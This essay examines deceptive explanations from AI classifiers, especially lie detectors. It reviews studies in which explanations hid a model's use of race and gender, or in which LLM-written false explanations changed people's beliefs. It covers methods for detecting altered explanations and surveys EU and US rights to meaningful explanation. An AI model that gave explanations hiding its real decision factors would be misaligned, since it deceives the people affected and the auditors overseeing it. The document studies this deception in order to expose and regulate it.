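Suppose an insurer's lie detector adds four contributions to a claimant's score: 0.5 for vague times, 0.4 for naming nobody, 0.3 for short answers and 0.2 for the claimant's postal district. The constant is −1.3, so the total is 0.1 and the verdict is "deceptive". The insurer's letter lists only the three largest contributions. All three figures are correct, but the claimant will think the verdict depended only on the statement. Without the postal district, the score would have been −0.1 and the claim would have passed.

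The omission could be an accident, if the designers kept the letter to three reasons for brevity and didn't foresee the problem. It would be careless if they knew that a fourth reason could decide a case and never checked how often it did. It would be deliberate if they stopped at three because the postal district usually comes fourth. The claimant forms the same false belief in each case. A developer can discover an accidental omission by testing the letter on readers, but an outsider may have to examine the model to discover a deliberate one.

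*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2022) describes several motives for deliberate deception. A company may want to conceal its use of forbidden information, such as an insurance applicant's health, or stop competitors from reconstructing its model. A bank employee who dislikes an applicant could refuse them a loan, claim that the AI system recommended the refusal, and make up the system's reasons.

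### Hiding a forbidden feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how well such concealment works. They used records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should and shouldn't use to predict who would flee or commit another crime. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

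The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, with rules that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They also produced three simpler sets of rules to explain the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
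|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is far too large for chance to explain.

An explanation can conceal the features a model uses because, as Rudin argued, it can match the model's output using other features correlated with them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such an explanation can hide a forbidden feature even if it agrees with the model on every case. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but most students whose explanations didn't mention race or gender still trusted the model.

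Six other students could ask for different explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group is tiny, but the result makes sense because these students could ask about a feature that the first explanation had left out.

### Catching altered explanations

Schneider and colleagues tested whether people notice when a system reports the opposite of its real label. They used a neural network that was 87% accurate at labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Participants saw either the network's real label or the opposite one, with highlights on the words that supported the label shown. The researchers recruited 200 people online and kept 140 after removing those who rushed or gave the same answer every time. Each person rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each of 25 labels was correct.

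The average was 3.74 for real labels and 3.58 for reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant but surprisingly small, given that most people can tell whether a reviewer liked a film. Some participants may not have read closely. No group saw reversed labels without highlights, so the experiment doesn't show how much the highlights contributed.

Programs could detect some alterations to the explanations themselves. The researchers removed certain words from the explanations or multiplied each word's importance by a random factor. They then trained a detector on labelled examples of honest and altered explanations. Its accuracy exceeded 90% when the changes were large, but rarely exceeded 60% when they were very small, compared with 50% for guessing.

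Auditors seldom have labelled examples, so Schneider and colleagues also trained 35 similar models to reproduce the system's reported verdicts. They then checked whether the system's explanations were outliers compared with those models' explanations. This reliably caught the random factors when they ranged from 0.2 to 1.8, but not when the range was much narrower. The method works less well where equally accurate models have very different explanations, because honest explanations also vary widely there.

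They also prove that a pair of cases can expose a hidden feature if the cases differ only in that feature but receive different verdicts. For example, an auditor could submit the same statement twice and change only the speaker's sex. However, no test can expose a consistent lie without some knowledge of the subject. If a system calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and gives suitable reasons each time, a person who knows nothing about cats and dogs can't tell that anything is wrong. Users of a lie detector are often in a similar position because they rarely find out who was lying.

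### What a false explanation adds to a false verdict

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, used an experiment on news headlines to separate the effect of a false explanation from that of the false verdict. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, write an honest and a deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. Each of the 589 participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could revise each rating after seeing an AI system's feedback. About half saw only verdicts, and the others also saw explanations.

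| Deceptive feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the false verdicts more than 40% more effective for both kinds of headline. Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones, because participants changed their ratings more after reading the deceptive ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and honest explanations often had less room to change a rating. Someone who has already rated a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

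Their earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also covered trivia, and one of its examples has the wrong label. They labeled "The black box in a plane is black" true and an explanation that the box is bright orange deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The main results don't depend on this item, but it shows that even researchers who study false explanations can mistake a true one for a false one.

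*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B, on exam questions. Each of 205 participants saw 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, all with explanations, and rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.38 | 4.75 |
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard | 4.72 | 4.52 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
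| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

On hard questions and in medicine, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. Across all ratings, they trusted wrong answers slightly less. Fan and colleagues emphasise that trust was nearly identical, at 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, but these averages cover only the roughly 65% of ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation. Everyone saw explanations, so the study shows where people accept wrong answers with good arguments but not how much the arguments increase trust.

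### Clinicians and a visible fault

In the examples so far, the explanation hid the problem. The University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues tested whether an explanation that reveals a fault helps people notice it. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

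Without AI, the clinicians were 73% accurate. The reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of that loss (the figures are rounded), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat or not at all.

These heatmaps did not mislead anyone the way the bail explanations did. Some highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to recognise that the bright area showed bone, realise that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. A sentence such as "this prediction is based mainly on the patient's age" would have made the fault much easier to see, although the experiment didn't test written explanations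 like this.

### Why a good explanation sounds like a correct one

People judge an explanation's accuracy partly by its style, because they can tell immediately whether it is clear and confident but often have no evidence to check whether it is accurate. This is reasonable in ordinary life, since someone who knows a subject well can usually explain it clearly and cite sources. Style is an unreliable guide with language models, because they can write a clear, confident argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

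The styles that worked best in the study by Fan and colleagues fit this account. Explanations with citations or statistics generally earned more trust, and a neutral tone usually did better than flattery or sympathy. Their ranking of particular combinations is less dependable because it lists one combination twice among the least persuasive, with different scores.

Even a useless reason can be persuasive. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which experimenters asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. People were more likely to agree when given a reason, and "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real one. The empty reason stopped working when the favour was larger. People may therefore examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake for them, but an investigator who accepts a bad reason for suspecting someone may suffer few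 of the consequences.

Checking the facts in an explanation may not expose the error either. Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot that blames vaccine production for climate change, citing two processes, lyophilisation and chromatography. A reader who looks them up will find that vaccine makers do use both, but the claim that these processes produce significant emissions is false. In the headline experiment, people were less likely to believe a false headline when the stated reason, even if true, would not have proved it. This suggests that people notice some gaps in an argument. A lie detector's explanation has such a gap if it correctly reports that a speaker glanced away and calls this a sign of deceit. Many readers won't notice the gap because they already believe that liars look away.

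Expertise helps when it gives the reader a separate way to check the answer. When participants in the study by Fan and colleagues said they had relied on their own knowledge, they rated their trust in right answers at 5.76 on average and in wrong ones at 4.47. But they relied on that knowledge for only about a fifth of the wrong answers. People with doctorates also trusted wrong answers less than right ones, but their average rating for wrong answers was still 4.31, above the midpoint of the scale. The clinicians were experts too, but the cases were hard and they got about a quarter of the diagnoses wrong on their own, so a prediction that disagreed with them could well have been right.

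Feeling knowledgeable about a topic protects people even less. In the preprint by Danry and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading deceptive explanations. Overconfidence could be the reason, but people rated their knowledge during the same task, so the explanations themselves may have made them feel better informed.

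### When explanations make people more careful

Explanations can also reduce overreliance, or following a machine when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. When a maze was hard, an explanation that was easy to check reduced overreliance, because following a marked path takes less work than finding one. On easy mazes, people could find the exit themselves, so an explanation saved them little work. Overreliance also depended on how difficult the explanation was and how much money a correct answer earned.

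As a rough rule, checking is worthwhile if

chance the machine is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the mistake > effort of checking

In a maze, the second term is close to 1, because a marked path that runs through a wall is plainly wrong. For the clinicians, it was much lower, because a bright patch on an X-ray doesn't prove that the diagnosis is wrong. For a lie detector that cites vagueness, it is close to zero, because the investigator can confirm that the statement is vague without learning anything about whether it is true.

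Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on healthy food choices that limited people's access to an AI system's recommendations. This significantly reduced overreliance, but participants found it more mentally demanding, which could discourage use. Danry and colleagues also report earlier work in which an AI system asked questions instead of giving explanations. The questions made people better at spotting logically flawed statements, even compared with people who received explanations from an always-correct system.

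Forming a judgement before seeing the AI system's is not enough to protect people from misleading explanations. In the headline experiment, everyone rated each headline before seeing the system's feedback, and the false feedback still changed their minds. A first judgement protects people only if they have good grounds for it. Someone choosing a healthy meal can reason about the ingredients, but people who judge lies unaided do little better than guessing, so an investigator's first view may be little more than a guess.

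### An investigator reading a lie detector's reasons

Investigators usually consult a lie detector because they already suspect something, and the detector's explanation may repeat that suspicion. Suppose one in five claimants is lying, and liars give vague accounts twice as often as honest claimants. A vague account then raises the probability of a lie from 20% to 33%. The detector, which also relies on vagueness, labels the account "deceptive". If the investigator treats this label as independent evidence of the same strength, their estimate rises to 50%. If they also count the detector's written reason, that the speaker avoided specifics, as a third piece of evidence, it rises to 67%. The estimate should have stayed at 33%, because the label and the reason both reflect the vagueness the investigator had already noticed.

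People may be more likely to act on a machine's accusation if they asked for its prediction. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues (2024), reports a large experiment that paid participants according to their decisions. Without an algorithm, people were reluctant to accuse others of lying. When one was available, only a minority asked for its prediction, but those who did usually made an accusation when it predicted a lie. They followed such predictions more readily than people who received them without asking, although they were not more inclined to accuse others in general. The algorithm was 67% accurate (*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2024), but participants did not know this.

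This finding may help explain why other experiments, including *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found people unwilling to accept a machine's accusations. An investigator who chooses to run a lie detector is more like the people who asked for a prediction. Von Schenk and colleagues can't say why those people followed it so readily. The participants may have thought the algorithm was accurate, or wanted to put some of the blame for a false accusation on it. They saw only a prediction, so the experiment doesn't show whether written reasons would have led to more accusations, though the headline results suggest that they could.

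A classifier's written reasons also make it easier for people to pass responsibility to the machine. An investigator who writes "I didn't believe him" in a file has to defend that judgement. If the file says "The system identified evasive language and inconsistent emotion", the statement looks like a finding, and a supervisor may approve it without asking who checked it. Schneider and colleagues imagine a dishonest bank employee who relies on this deference, but an honest investigator can also benefit from it unintentionally.

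Telling people how accurate a system is removes some of their unearned trust in it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, people judged whether game show transcripts were truthful with the help of AI advice. When they relied on a poor adviser without knowing how good it was, they detected the truth less well than they did alone. Their performance recovered when they learned how poor the adviser was. The accuracy has to be measured on cases like the investigator's own, since a figure from hotel reviews would mislead someone deciding a robbery claim.

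Investigators can also record their evidence before they see the verdict, so they can more easily notice when the detector's reasons only repeat the verdict. They can then treat each reason as a question to follow up. If the detector flags a claimant for not saying when a burglary happened, the investigator can ask and check the answer against the alarm company's log. The log is evidence about the burglary itself, and can clear the claimant or count against them.

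## What the person judged needs, and what the law calls meaningful

People who are accused of lying, refused credit or turned away at a border partly because of a classifier usually want to change the result. An explanation is contestable if it lets them find an error, dispute a reason or learn what would have led to a different decision. It has to be faithful, because disputing a reason that played no part in the decision achieves nothing, but a faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it.

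Suppose a linear lie detector scores the transcript of a border interview that a traveller gave through an interpreter. The numbers are invented.

| Word | Weight | Times in transcript | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "perhaps" | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| "they" | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| "hotel" | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

With a constant of −0.8, the total is 0.3, so the verdict is "deceptive" and the officer refuses entry. The traveller then receives the complete list of weights, which shows that "perhaps" counts against her but not that the transcript contains it three times. She never said the word herself. The interpreter used it to translate a polite expression in her language, and with one fewer "perhaps" the total would have been −0.1.

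She needs the transcript and the word counts to find this error, and the constant to show that it mattered. She needs to know how often honest travellers say "perhaps", especially through interpreters, to dispute whether it is a sign of lying at all. The weights give her none of this information, even though they are perfectly accurate.

Telling her what would have changed the verdict might help, depending on which change the authority picks. "One 'perhaps' fewer" would lead her to the mistranslation. "One more mention of the hotel" is just as true, since it would lower the score to −0.2, but it would leave the mistake hidden. Shanklin and colleagues cite research warning that because post-hoc explanations are ambiguous, companies can choose ones that are hard to contest. The example shows that an interpretable model can allow the same choice.

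### Europe's right to meaningful information

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's non-binding preamble. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it is a right to an explanation.

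The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that this was enough, so CK went to court again.

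The Viennese court suspected that the explanation was false. The information sent to CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet she had been refused a €10 contract because of the agency's actual assessment. An expert appointed by the court listed what the agency should disclose: the data it had used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

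The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, but ruled that CK can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she might not understand them. The agency can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. For a credit profile, the national court could find it enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the actual assessment differed from the one CK received, the agency has to explain the difference.

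The Court also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the law refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to significant information. The English and German words can mean both intelligible and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and said the right's main purpose is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. This standard therefore combines faithfulness, understanding and contestability.

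It is less clear how to prove that an explanation meets the standard. The Viennese court asked whether CK must receive enough detail to check that the explanation is true. The Court of Justice pointed out that she can check her personal data through the ordinary right of access, but it did not require that she receive enough detail to check the logic herself. Someone who receives a plausible but false explanation may therefore need a regulator or a court to expose it.

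The ruling on trade secrets makes that easier. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Instead, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An expert could therefore test an explanation against the real model even if CK never saw the formula. Companies can also give faithful reasons for single decisions without publishing the whole model, as Zhong and colleagues showed with secret credit rules.

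The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it, so human involvement does not always defeat the right. Compliance, which researchers measure to study how people use explanations, could therefore become legal evidence. If officers follow nearly every verdict of a lie detector, the person accused has a better case than if the officers often overrule it. Police investigations come under a separate directive, whose right of access does not mention the logic involved.

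### Lie detectors in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 generally allows lie detectors, but Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes "polygraphs or similar tools" in policing and in migration, asylum and border control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, count voice-stress analysis, eye tracking and software that interprets facial expressions or speech cues as similar tools. One example is a system that analyses a traveller's answers and gives the border guard a "supplementary credibility indicator". Leaving the final decision to a guard does not exempt the system, because the guard may rely on it too much.

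How a system is classified depends on what its provider intends it to do. Under the draft, software that transcribes police interviews and flags a higher pitch or faster speech is not a lie detector if it draws no conclusion about truthfulness, though it might count as emotion recognition. That leaves a gap, because an officer who believes that liars speak at a higher pitch will still take the flag as a sign of lying. The draft puts systems that judge witnesses' credibility from the consistency of their statements under a separate entry, on the reliability of evidence, and systems that assess the plausibility of asylum seekers' accounts under another. The traveller's transcript-based detector would probably be high-risk under at least one of these entries.

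An insurer's detector may not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The list in Annex III is exhaustive, and its entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not the investigation of burglary claims. A system that inferred a claimant's emotions from their face or voice could still fall under the entry on emotion recognition, but one that read only the written claim probably would not.

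Two articles of the Act deal most directly with explanations. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the organisation using it instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The instructions must also help users interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right plainly covers decisions that people make with a system's help, although other laws can restrict the right.

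Schmitt and colleagues observed that a draft of the Act did not define a meaningful explanation, and the final text doesn't either. A border authority might tell the traveller that an automated credibility indicator was one of four factors in its decision. That describes the system's role, but it would not help her discover the mistranslated "perhaps". A court could decide that the words the indicator was based on are among the "main elements of the decision", but Article 86 does not expressly require the authority to disclose them.

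### What applies in December 2026

Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR right to meaningful information | May 2018 |
| AI Act: right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
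| AI Act: duty to tell people when an emotion-recognition system is analysing them, with exceptions for criminal investigations | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: classification of Annex III systems as high-risk, instructions for use, and duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case | 2 December 2027 |

The amending regulation neither changed nor postponed Article 86. But the article covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An authority could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. The person affected could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that legislators who wanted to delay the right could easily have said so. The regulation doesn't expressly settle this. Even if the right can be used now, the traveller may not know there is anything to ask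 about, because the duty to tell her about a high-risk system has been delayed.

If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before the postponed date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. A border agency that starts using a lie detector in November 2027 and never changes the design could therefore have until 2030. According to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, AI components of certain large EU information systems have until the end of 2030. The Commission must publish its final guidelines on classification by August 2027.

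### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American credit law has a narrower and more concrete requirement. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting would also be insufficient, because it doesn't identify what counted against CK. The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

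The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness, so faithfulness takes priority over plausibility. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how long would have been enough. The applicant can check the lender's address history for errors, but can't tell whether a small one changed the result.

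The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Keeping the list short is sensible for readers, but it forces the lender to rank the factors, and Shanklin and colleagues showed that reasonable methods can rank them differently.

### Meaningful and accurate as separate principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates understanding from faithfulness in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which is guidance, not law. The "explanation" principle is that a system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, and the "meaningful" principle is that the intended recipients can understand them. "Explanation accuracy" is faithfulness, meaning that the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output or how it works. "Knowledge limits" means that the system operates only in the conditions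 it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

Under NIST's definition, a clear but invented reason could be meaningful even though it is inaccurate. It could not satisfy the Court of Justice, because it wouldn't describe the procedure actually applied. NIST's narrower definition is more convenient for testing, since a developer can ask recipients what they understood and separately compare the explanation with the model. The Court's broader one is better for the person judged, who needs an explanation that is both understandable and accurate. The principle of knowledge limits might have helped the traveller most. The detector was designed for direct interviews, so it should not have been used on one conducted through an interpreter, however well its verdict was explained.

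### The evidence each standard calls for

None of these standards prescribes a particular test or pass mark. An organisation defending its explanations would need different evidence under each.

| Standard | Evidence needed | What could remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted in 2025 | The explanation matches the procedure applied, and the person can understand it | Whether the features are real signs of the outcome |
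| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's accuracy and limitations | Whether the person judged understands the reasons |
| AI Act, Article 86 | How the output entered the decision | Whether the reasons behind the output are faithful |
| Regulation B | The stated factors were the principal reasons | Whether applicants can find an error that mattered |
| NIST principles | Recipients understand the explanation, and it reflects the system | Whether it helps anyone contest a decision |

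Researchers could test contestability by planting one decisive error in each of several interview transcripts and asking volunteers to appeal on behalf of the speakers. Some volunteers would receive only the weights, and others would also receive the transcript, the word counts and the constant. The researchers would count how many in each group found the error and showed that it changed the verdict. They should also include transcripts without errors, because volunteers whose explanation led them to challenge everything would also find every error.

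An honest traveller whose transcript contains no errors has a harder case to make. Her best argument may be that the detector often labels honest people as deceptive, particularly those who speak through interpreters. Article 13 will entitle the border agency to information about the system's accuracy, but neither Article 86 nor the GDPR right expressly gives her access to it.
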